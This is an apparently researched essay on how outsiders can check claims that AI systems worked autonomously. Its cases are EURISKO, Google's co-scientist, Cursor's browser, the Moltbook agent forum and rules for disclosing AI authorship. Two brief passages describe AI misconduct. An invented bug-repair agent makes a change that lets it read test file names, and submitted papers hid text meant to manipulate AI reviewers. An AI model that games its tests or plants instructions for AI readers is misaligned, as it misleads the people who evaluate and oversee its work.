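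The claim that the runs were unguided has not been disproved, but it rests only on Lenat's word. Nobody has established his original explanation, that the heuristics made the discoveries possible. In 1976, the source code and a log of every rule AM used and everything the user typed would have settled much of this. The user's input matters because one of AM's rules, quoted by a commenter under *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, raised the priority of tasks involving anything the user had recently mentioned. Lenat had considered tracing each heuristic's contribution, but this was hard because he had woven many of them together in the code.

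The code for AM and EURISKO turned up in November 2023. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that it had been in a public archive of Stanford files, under a password that lapsed after Lenat's death. Researchers can now read the code, which was unavailable to Ritchie and Hanna.

### EURISKO

AM's successor, EURISKO, could invent heuristics as well as concepts. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program designed a fleet for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. The fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

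EURISKO changed a fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules that guided later changes. Most players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and full of small weapons. EURISKO also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 people, enough for the ship to fight as before.

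The evidence of human steering comes from Lenat, who operated EURISKO. He typed in 146 concepts about the game and supplied the first fleet. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he deleted heuristics that he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. At that rate he would have intervened about a hundred times. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and added that neither could have won alone.

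Outsiders have had little to examine except this account. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own* repeats the split and mentions some 10,000 simulated battles. Over 1,300 hours, that is about eight minutes per battle, within Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. The commenter on the replication post thinks 40% is probably too generous, but bases this on Lenat's motive to promote his software. The commenter also thinks EURISKO may have been little more than a tool for tedious calculations. Lenat maintained that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognized the significance of most of them.

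Lenat's 60/40 split of the credit between himself and EURISKO probably reflects his sense of how much work each had done. It can't be a measurement. If neither could have won alone, removing either one turns a win into a loss, so each gets 100% of the credit by that test, while the Shapley value gives each half. The split is still more informative than many later descriptions. White_Flame, for example, credits AM and EURISKO with "autonomously making interesting discoveries" and doesn't mention Lenat's 60%.

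EURISKO kept a partial record of where its concepts came from. Each concept had one slot for the person or heuristic that created it and another for the date and time. The entry for the energy gun shows that Lenat made it on 4 June 1981 at 16:19 by editing the entry for a nuclear missile. Anyone with the final files could therefore count how many of the winning design rules came from the program. However, the slots don't show what Lenat deleted or rewarded, and a dated list of those decisions would have settled the question. Someone has now run EURISKO on modern software "with almost no changes", and the archive also contains files for the game. If these are complete, researchers might be able to settle the question by repeating the search without Lenat's morning reviews.

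### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in early 2025, is a team of agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model. Google Research called it a collaborative tool for scientists and said it should produce "demonstrably novel research hypotheses". The most widely reported example involved phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Some pieces of DNA that move between bacteria make their own shells but need a phage's tail to enter a new cell. These pieces of DNA occur in many kinds of bacteria, although any one phage infects only a few. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out that this is because the shells can attach to the tails of different phages.

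The team had not published this when it gave the puzzle to the co-scientist, and the system's top suggestion was the same explanation. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the researchers had held back their results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have had access to them. It had only Costa's research question, introduction and list of references.

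*Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a New Scientist article, reports that the system's input included a 2023 paper by the same team on how these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The researchers then thought that the shells could use only tails from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that the shells could also pick up tails floating outside. The co-scientist therefore started with most of the answer, and may have reached the rest by overlooking the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

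Penadés readily agreed that all the pieces were already in print, and credited the system with putting them together. In Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Costa likewise praised its potential to synthesize available evidence and point to the most important questions. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" and that she wasn't surprised an AI could make new knowledge from existing information.

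It is still impressive that the system used published findings to produce a correct hypothesis that people had confirmed only in unpublished experiments. Claims about speed need more care. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* compares the result with a decade of human work, but some of that work presumably went into the 2023 paper that the system read.

Costa's introduction may also have steered the AI, though nobody has proved this or ruled it out. If he wrote it after his team knew the answer, his choice of facts and references could have pointed toward that answer. The exact input and the date he wrote it would have shown how likely this was. A stronger check would have compared the original run with one using an introduction by a colleague who didn't know the answer, and with another that left out the 2023 paper.

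When Gary Peltz of Stanford used the co-scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring, he published his single prompt and the system's response in a supplementary file, so readers can judge the system's suggestions in light of what he gave it. He told PsyPost that the prompt was "carefully prepared" and specified both the research area and the experimental methods.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that hundreds of its agents had built a web browser from scratch. They had worked for about a week and written more than a million lines of code. Cursor published the code, so other programmers could try to compile it, look through the commit history (the series of saved changes) and check which existing software it used.

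The published version did not compile at first, but Cursor soon fixed that. The program could display real web pages, though with visible faults. It relied on open-source components, including the HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, a browser engine that people had developed over many years.

None of this shows that a person steered the agents. A program that doesn't compile is evidence of poor quality, and if anything suggests that nobody was carefully correcting the work. The borrowed parsers contradict the "from scratch" claim, because people had solved part of the problem before the run began. But professional programmers routinely use such components, and choosing a suitable one is itself a contribution. The remaining claim was that many agents could work on one large program for days and produce something that partly worked.

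Two records would have prevented most of the argument. An automatic test of every saved version would have shown when the browser compiled. A list of the borrowed components would have shown how much of the browser the agents wrote, and whether a person or an agent chose each component.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum on which only AI agents could post. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Karpathy called it one of the most "incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Some researchers also assumed the agents were independent. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as an "AI-only society" and asks whether its autonomous agents influenced one another.

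*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarizes outside investigations of Moltbook. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and its contents showed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million registered agents. The news site 404 Media reported that anyone could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. These findings show that people could pose as agents and that some famous examples were misleading, but not who was behind the other posts.

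Li tried to work this out from their timing. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, a program with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at set intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. Moltbook's standard instructions set the interval at four hours or more. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

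CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

An account that posts at intervals of 4, 6, 4 and 6 hours has the same 5-hour average as one that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours, but their coefficients of variation (CoV) are 0.23 and 1.6, respectively. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

Over fourteen days, only 9,838 of 55,932 Moltbook accounts posted the five times that the method requires, so most accounts were left unclassified. Of those that qualified, 15.3% were autonomous by Li's definition, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The autonomous and human-influenced groups made up about 3% and 10% of all accounts.

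#### The service interruption

The main check on this method came from the security breach that forced Moltbook offline. Before it reopened on 3 February, the operators reset every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that people actively running their agents would notice and return sooner than people who had left theirs alone. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

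This is some evidence that irregular timing goes with an attentive owner. It doesn't show that the owner chose the words, since somebody can reconnect an agent promptly and then leave it to post by itself. Li also gives two incompatible explanations of the return. In one passage, Li says that human-driven accounts came back first because people had to reconnect them. In another, Li says that regular agents needed no manual reconnection and resumed before the human operators did, which raised the autonomous share to 47.9% over the next few days. The figures could still both be right, since they cover different periods, but the test was weak if either order of return would have counted as confirmation.

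The interruption could also distort the CoV. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a week, except during a 44-hour outage, would have 31 intervals of 4 hours and one of 44, giving a CoV of about 1.35. Li's method would label this perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. The published description of the calculation mentions removing intervals shorter than a second, but not removing the gap caused by the outage. The length of that gap is also uncertain, because Li calls it 44 hours but the start and end times in the methods section are 68 hours apart. Li says the study took under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

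#### What timing can't show

Posting on a regular timer doesn't prove that the agent chose what to post. Every OpenClaw agent has a file describing its personality, and an owner could write "start a religion" into it, then let the heartbeat trigger the posts. The accounts that Li calls autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, although the standard instructions allow at most six checks a day. Many of them probably ran on another timer, perhaps a script their owner had written.

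Li's best evidence of human manipulation is extremely regular activity by four accounts. They produced 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds, which strongly suggests a shared script. Li treats precise timing as a sign of human control here and as a sign of autonomy in the main analysis, although in both cases it mostly shows that a machine controlled the timing.

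Li's conclusion that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous account attracted the most attention. Li examined six phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, but could classify the timing of only four of the originating accounts. Three were irregular and one was in between. Only 15.3% of classifiable accounts were regular, so four picked at random would include no regular account about half the time.

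Li also notes that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of all posts after the restart, and takes this to mean that they depended on people. But the phrase "my human" also became almost four times rarer, which Li attributes to a disruption of the site's own topic suggestions. Topics on a forum can also lose popularity without any outside cause.

Li acknowledges the most serious weakness, that nobody knew for certain which posts had a person behind them. Without posts of known origin, no one can calculate the method's error rate. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional language and the type of owner account, showed no significant relationship with timing, so they couldn't confirm the labels either. A fairly small experiment could test the method directly. Researchers could set up a hundred agents, prompt a randomly chosen half by hand, and see how many the CoV classifies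 correctly.

The claim that Moltbook was a society of independent agents did not hold up, because the database showed how easily people could control them. It remains unproven that people wrote the most famous posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that the agents barely adapted to one another, but if people were prompting many of the accounts, this finding may partly describe how those people used the site. A server log could have settled much of this by recording whether each post came from a heartbeat, a reply to another agent or a manual command. Finding out whether an owner had asked for the religion would also require the personality file and the prompts.

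### Comparing the methods of detection

An outsider can choose between five kinds of check, each of which answers a different question.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | How much human knowledge the program contains, and which components it borrows | What people typed while it ran |
| Reading the commit history | The order of the changes, the account that saved each one, and whether each version works | The prompts behind a change |
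| Analyzing timing | Whether a timer or script probably set the pace | Who decided on the content |
| Searching earlier publications | Which parts of the answer already existed | Whether the system used them, and who supplied them |
| Replication | Whether the result depends on a particular kind of help | What happened in the original run |

The best first check is to search earlier publications, because this needs no cooperation from the people making the claim. In the co-scientist case, one paper changed the meaning of the result. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since the source may be obscure or the operator may have supplied the idea privately.

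Source code is firmer evidence, and in Cursor's case anyone could see the borrowed parsers in it. But code is hard to interpret when human knowledge is spread through it, as it was in AM. Even a complete copy of AM won't show whether Lenat typed a hint during a particular run.

Commit histories can overstate or understate the human contribution because they identify the account that saved a change, which may not belong to its author. An engineer can paste in an agent's code and save it under their own name, or edit a file by hand on a computer that saves everything under the agent's name. A burst of repairs from a human account just before an announcement is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a human wrote them.

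Timing is the only one of these methods that an outsider can apply to tens of thousands of accounts at once. It is useful for choosing which accounts to investigate, but too unreliable for accusing a particular operator. It will probably become less reliable as people learn about it, since anyone can schedule prompts at regular intervals.

The clearest proof of steering came from outside these methods. For EURISKO, it came from Lenat's own paper, and for Moltbook, from an unprotected database and from tracing individual screenshots. When a result is disputed, asking the operator for the prompts and the intervention log will often reveal more than a clever outside analysis. If the operator refuses, the claim of autonomy is left unsupported, though the refusal doesn't prove there was hidden help.

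Replication is the only method that tests whether the human help was necessary, but a fair replication can become impossible over time. EURISKO doesn't learn from the internet, so researchers can still rerun it without exposing it to the published answer. The co-scientist's hypothesis has now been published, and newer language models may have been trained on it. A fair rerun would need the original version of Gemini 2.0 and the original input, with no access to anything published since.

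## Writing the disclosure

Lenat recorded how often he intervened while EURISKO ran, and what he did. Most developers of AI research systems now disclose less. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) audited a sample of these systems as of mid-2026 and found that most developers publish their code but few publish a record of a run.

### What published systems disclose

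The team searched research archives for work on AI agents, using twelve groups of search terms, and had 125 records after removing duplicates. It kept 35 works after screening and coded 26 in detail. Two of these were a study and a position paper, and the other 24 were systems that someone could run. Five came from neighboring fields and served as a contrast, including CAMEO, a materials-science platform older than today's language-model agents. One coder read each text in full and recorded the stages of research the system covered, its autonomy level, how the developers evaluated it, what they released, where people took part, how anyone checked that the results were new, and how the developers selected those results.

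| Released or disclosed | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point where a person enters | 88% |
| Code | 83% |
| Prompts | 71% |
| Selection of results | 67% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method of checking novelty | 38% |

A seed fixes a program's random choices, and a trace records its prompts, tool calls and outputs, which the code alone doesn't show.

The 88% is the share of systems that had a point where people enter, though Ding and colleagues' checklist treats it as the share that state where that point is. The other three systems run to the end by themselves once somebody starts them. On the checklist's reading, a developer who truthfully wrote "nobody" would seem to have disclosed nothing. The 67% may be too high, because The AI Scientist-v2 gets a "yes" for selection, which is supposed to cover the number of attempts, although its developers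 never said how many manuscripts it wrote.

Nine of the 24 systems had closed loops or were said to have them. Seven were mechanical reruns, in which a benchmark score, an automated reviewer or some other internal measure triggered the next step. Karpathy's autoresearch would probably count as mechanical too. Another of the nine had a closed loop according to its developers, but their released material didn't show one. CAMEO was the only system in which an outside check, a physical measurement, determined the next experiment. "Mechanical" describes how a system judges its results, not whether people helped. According to the audit, people approved individual steps in CAMEO and its developers released no code, so the only externally validated loop was not very independent or easy to inspect.

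Ding and colleagues warn that some of these labels are unreliable. A second coder relabeled ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the labels for released material, 60% for novelty checks and for selection, and 50% for autonomy level. The second coder read only the abstracts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the full-text labels were right. The "seven of nine" figure depends on the autonomy labels, so it is less reliable than the 83% for code. The 83% shows only that the code was public, since the team didn't test whether it ran.

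### What the proposals ask for

Ding and colleagues end with a checklist for reviewers. It includes a list of the points where people intervened, code that runs, seeds or traces, a novelty check, and the number of attempts with the rule for choosing among them. It also includes three items that the audit didn't measure: the source and tuning of the baseline, an evaluator independent of the system that produced the result, and hypotheses with a date that proves they came before the results. Each item has a minimum standard of evidence. For example, a trace has to contain enough to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot isn't sufficient.

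A different approach is to match the form of credit to the AI's role. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, defines four levels:

- A tool carries out computations that people specify, and gets a citation or a mention in the methods section.
- An assistant suggests options, and gets an acknowledgement with details of the model.
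- A collaborator generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and gets a structured contribution statement.
- An autonomous discoverer produces the core findings, and gets a mandatory section of its own, alongside a statement in which named people take responsibility.

This spares someone who only used AI to check their grammar from filling in the same form as someone who ran an autonomous laboratory. But it relies on autonomy and intellectual contribution rising together, and often they don't. A random search can run unattended for a week without contributing an idea, and an assistant that answers one question may supply a paper's central idea.

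The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper. Authors had to report the balance of human and AI work separately for four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analyzing the data, and writing. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the four categories they chose from, which were A (at least 95% human), B (mostly human), C (mostly AI) and D (at least 95% AI).

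Authors chose D for every stage in 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions, but in only 14.9% of the accepted papers. The organizers infer that better work tended to involve more human help. The evidence for this is weak because 14.9% is only about seven papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among complete submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

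The categories also don't specify what the percentage measures. In the project to reduce mistakes on noisy recordings, the engineer's three hints took three minutes of a 20-hour run, which suggests Category D, but led to 88% of the improvement, which suggests Category B.

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, wants authors to declare which types of work the AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses or writing code, and to name the person responsible for verifying each one. Authors would also report the exact model version, access date, system prompts and sampling settings, and archive all exchanges with the agent.

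IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* presents the quickest proposal to use, a toolkit that grew out of He and colleagues' survey on authorship. The user answers questions about how much the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the work. The toolkit then generates a standard statement, much as Creative Commons generates a license.

| Proposal | How it describes the AI's part | Most useful requirement | Main gap for a claim of self-improvement |
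|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | By listing where people entered | Attempts, selection rule and traces | How much each person's help mattered |
| Caparelli Piochi | One of four levels | Named people who take responsibility | Differences between stages |
| Bianchi and colleagues | One of four categories per stage | A separate answer for each stage | Interventions and attempts |
| Mo | Standard types of contribution | Full logs and exact settings | A count of attempts |
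| IBM Research | A proportion and a list of contributions | Who reviewed and approved the work | Evidence for the answers |

None of the five requires a rerun without human help, although a rerun is the most direct test of whether the agent needed that help. An operator can combine the most useful parts of all five and add the rerun.

### A specimen

Suppose a company sells an agent that repairs bugs in other people's software. Two of its engineers let the agent rewrite its own scaffold, and the company announces the result:

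"Over 30 hours, our agent autonomously rewrote itself with minimal human oversight, improving its success rate by more than 40%. Our engineers verified the changes, and the agent's code is public."

The company could defend every phrase of this. A full disclosure of the same invented run could read:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent edited its own scaffold and then solved 58% of 200 repair tasks, up from 41%. It never saw these tasks during the search. The language model did not change. |
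| Stages and levels (Epoch scale) | Choosing the goal: 0. Writing the test: 3. Proposing and trying changes: 4. Selecting the run: 0. Checking: 2. Writing up: 4. |
| Starting files | We sent a colleague the hash of all the files before launch. The instructions were our ninth version, and we publish all nine. |
| Interventions | Engineer A sent 26 messages: 21 approvals, 2 relayed error messages, 1 correction and 2 hints. The hints were to read the failed tests before editing and to keep notes between tasks. Engineer B coded the messages without knowing the results and identified the same two hints. |
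| Attempts | We launched 15 runs: 8 pilots, one for each earlier version of the instructions, 3 runs that crashed and 4 that finished. The last four solved 44%, 46%, 49% and 58% of the tasks. Only the best one received hints. |
| Selection | Before launch, we decided to publish the run with the highest score on a separate set of 100 tasks. |
| Checking | Engineer A spent six hours reading the 14 changes the agent kept, and removed one that let it read the names of the test files. With that change, the score was 61%. |
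| Results with and without help | Three reruns with the same hints and correction averaged 54%. Five reruns in which a script answered "continue" averaged 46%. Five more of these with the first version of the instructions averaged 43%. We did not test whether the original agent could have made all the changes. |
| Withheld | We withhold three messages that describe an unreleased product. None is a hint. An outside reviewer has read them. |
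| Responsibility and interests | Engineer A answers for the run and the check, and Engineer B for the test. Our company sells the agent. |

The announcement invites several wrong conclusions:

| Phrase | What a reader would probably infer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "rewrote itself" | The AI model improved | Only the scaffold changed |
| "autonomously", "minimal human oversight" | The ideas were all the agent's | An engineer gave two hints, and reruns without help gained 5 points instead of 13 |
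| "more than 40%" | The agent now solves 40 more tasks in every hundred | It solves 17 more in the best of four runs, and 8 more on average |
| "verified the changes" | The changes passed the check | An engineer removed one that exposed part of the test |
| "code is public" | Anyone can repeat the result | A repeat also needs the model version, the instructions and the hints |

The last two averages also show human help that the intervention count does not include. With the first version of the instructions and no messages, the agent gained only 2 points. Eight rounds of human rewriting raised the gain to 5 points before the published run began.

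Where the disclosure appears also matters. In their author contributions, Yamada and colleagues say that three members of the team read and validated many AI-written papers to select the submissions, and that one of them had tailored the system to the workshop. The disclosure is honest, but people who read only the abstract will see "fully autonomous" and miss it. The bug-repair company could put the main facts in the headline claim: "With two hints from an engineer, our agent raised its score from 41% to 58% in the best of four completed runs. Without help, it averaged 46%."

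A small team that can't afford 13 reruns can still write, "We did no reruns without help, so we don't know whether the agent needed the hints." Mo recommends being equally open about results that nobody can reproduce.

### Who counts as an author

A disclosure can describe what the AI did without settling whether to list it as an author. Almost all journals and conferences don't allow AI authors, mainly because an AI can't be held accountable. Caparelli Piochi explains that an AI system can't sign a copyright agreement, testify in a misconduct investigation, face sanctions for fabricating data, or answer critics after publication. Caparelli Piochi still holds people responsible for the checks they designed and the decision to publish, even when they can't explain the AI's reasoning.

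Mathematicians have taken a similar position in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. It reserves credit and responsibility for people. Part of its argument is that AI hides a great deal of human work, because models often return ideas from published papers without citing them. The declaration asks authors to try to find those sources and to say so when they can't.

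King disagrees about credit, which he treats as separate from legal responsibility. He would give an AI system substantial credit if there is evidence that it produced the essential hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the main interpretation, and that the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Applying this counterfactual standard requires a provenance record and, ideally, a comparison with people working alone.

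Some results are credited to a company or an AI model. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, treats OpenAI as the author of a mathematical result from one of the company's internal models. Bianchi and colleagues report that all 48 papers accepted at Agents4Science named an AI model as first author. Naming the company gives readers somebody to hold responsible, but it doesn't separate the model's work from that of the staff who prompted it and checked the results. Naming the model makes the AI's part visible, but nobody can hold a model accountable for errors. Listing human authors gives readers people to hold accountable but can hide the AI's part.

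Computational Complexity distinguishes between private and public models. It argues that a model becomes a tool once the company releases it, even if a researcher solves an open problem with a single prompt. The researcher should then disclose what the model did, without adding the company as an author. The distinction makes sense for responsibility, since only the company can examine a run of its private model, but less sense for credit, because the same model could produce the same proof the day before its release or the day after.

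GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 after Liam Price prompted it, and experts then verified the solution. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Dahlgren asks who the author is. The model may have caused the result, Price may deserve recognition for choosing the problem, and the experts are best placed to vouch for the proof. A contribution statement can record all three roles.

A result with a formal proof still needs a disclosure. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published 17 million lines of formal proof the same day. A computer can check every line, but the lines don't show how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

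*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes, as a compromise, extending CRediT, the list of contributor roles that most major journals already use. For each role, the disclosure would state what people did, how much the AI was involved and how autonomously it worked, without making the AI an author. This would also let researchers study whether AI replaces human contributors in particular roles. It seems the most practical of these options, because journals could adopt it without first agreeing on whether a machine deserves credit.

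### Why disclosures fail

People have reasons to hide the AI's work. IBM's software developers were supposed to tag code where they had used the company's AI coding assistant, but IBM Research found that they were reluctant to, in some cases because they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew. Caparelli Piochi cites a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% had used AI on manuscripts but only 14% reported disclosing it. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans on AI authors encourage researchers to hide or minimize the AI's contribution.

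Their own conference created the opposite incentive, to understate human help, because a paper qualified only if an AI had done most of the work. Human co-authors could still offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback. Companies that sell agents have an even stronger reason to play down human help. A form whose only question is "Did you use AI?" will catch people who conceal AI use, but it will miss engineers' contributions that a company leaves out.

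Authors also leave out AI statements because nobody expects one. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. He found no statement in 85. Another 53 reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for purposes such as language or figures, and 6 said no AI was used. Because so few papers explicitly deny using AI, readers can't take a missing statement to mean that people did all the work. De Bie recommends that authors include a statement even if they used no AI. If they did use it, he recommends naming the model, the theorem or section it helped with, and what it did there. He also wants authors to disclose money or early access from AI companies.

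Requiring a statement isn't enough if the rule is vague. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. One paper's authors admitted they had never read it. Few authors who broke the rule faced any penalty, and few who followed it gave enough detail to be useful. Springer has told at least one journal's editors that it will make AI statements obligatory by the end of 2026, so it will face the same problem.

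Confidentiality is a better excuse for leaving things out, but it is also a convenient one. Some of the mathematicians who replied to De Bie refused to name the model they had used. A company may have to protect customer data, security details or a training method, but it can still say what kind of material is missing and whether the claim depends on it. METR secured the right to say both when Anthropic redacted its assessment. The company can also let an outsider read the full log.

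Detailed records also take time to keep. Mo warns that heavy requirements could shut out groups with little money and discourage people from trying unfinished ideas. The amount of detail should therefore depend on the claim. A researcher who says an agent helped with some code can write two sentences, while a company announcing self-improvement should provide the full table.

Disclosure can't solve every problem of credit, because an operator can publish every prompt and still not know whose ideas the agent used. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that models combine ideas from many documents without keeping links to their sources. The paper calls for new citation standards and for separate categories for original framing and AI-assisted execution.

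#### What enforcement could check

Editors could check more than they do now by using software to test whether the code runs, whether the starting files match the hash, whether the run numbers have gaps, and whether the message count matches the transcript. Agents4Science used software to look up every reference, and Bianchi and colleagues report that only about 44% of submissions had no detected problems. The software also caught two papers with hidden text meant to manipulate the AI reviewers. For the A to D categories, however, the organizers relied solely on the authors' own reports.

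Random audits would help with the parts that software can't judge. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 papers, 10% of the disclosures are false, and an auditor who reads the full log can always tell. If the conference audits 30 papers at random, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one false disclosure (1 − 0.9^30). But each dishonest author has only a 3% chance of being audited, so the penalty would have to be serious to deter anyone. For the few claims that will influence policy or investment, it would be better to audit every one and pay for a hands-off rerun.

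Even a thorough audit will miss a hint given by phone unless a participant mentions it. The operator could at least sign a statement that nobody gave the agent or its operator advice outside the log. If a colleague later describes the phone call, an editor will find a false statement much easier to act on than an omission.
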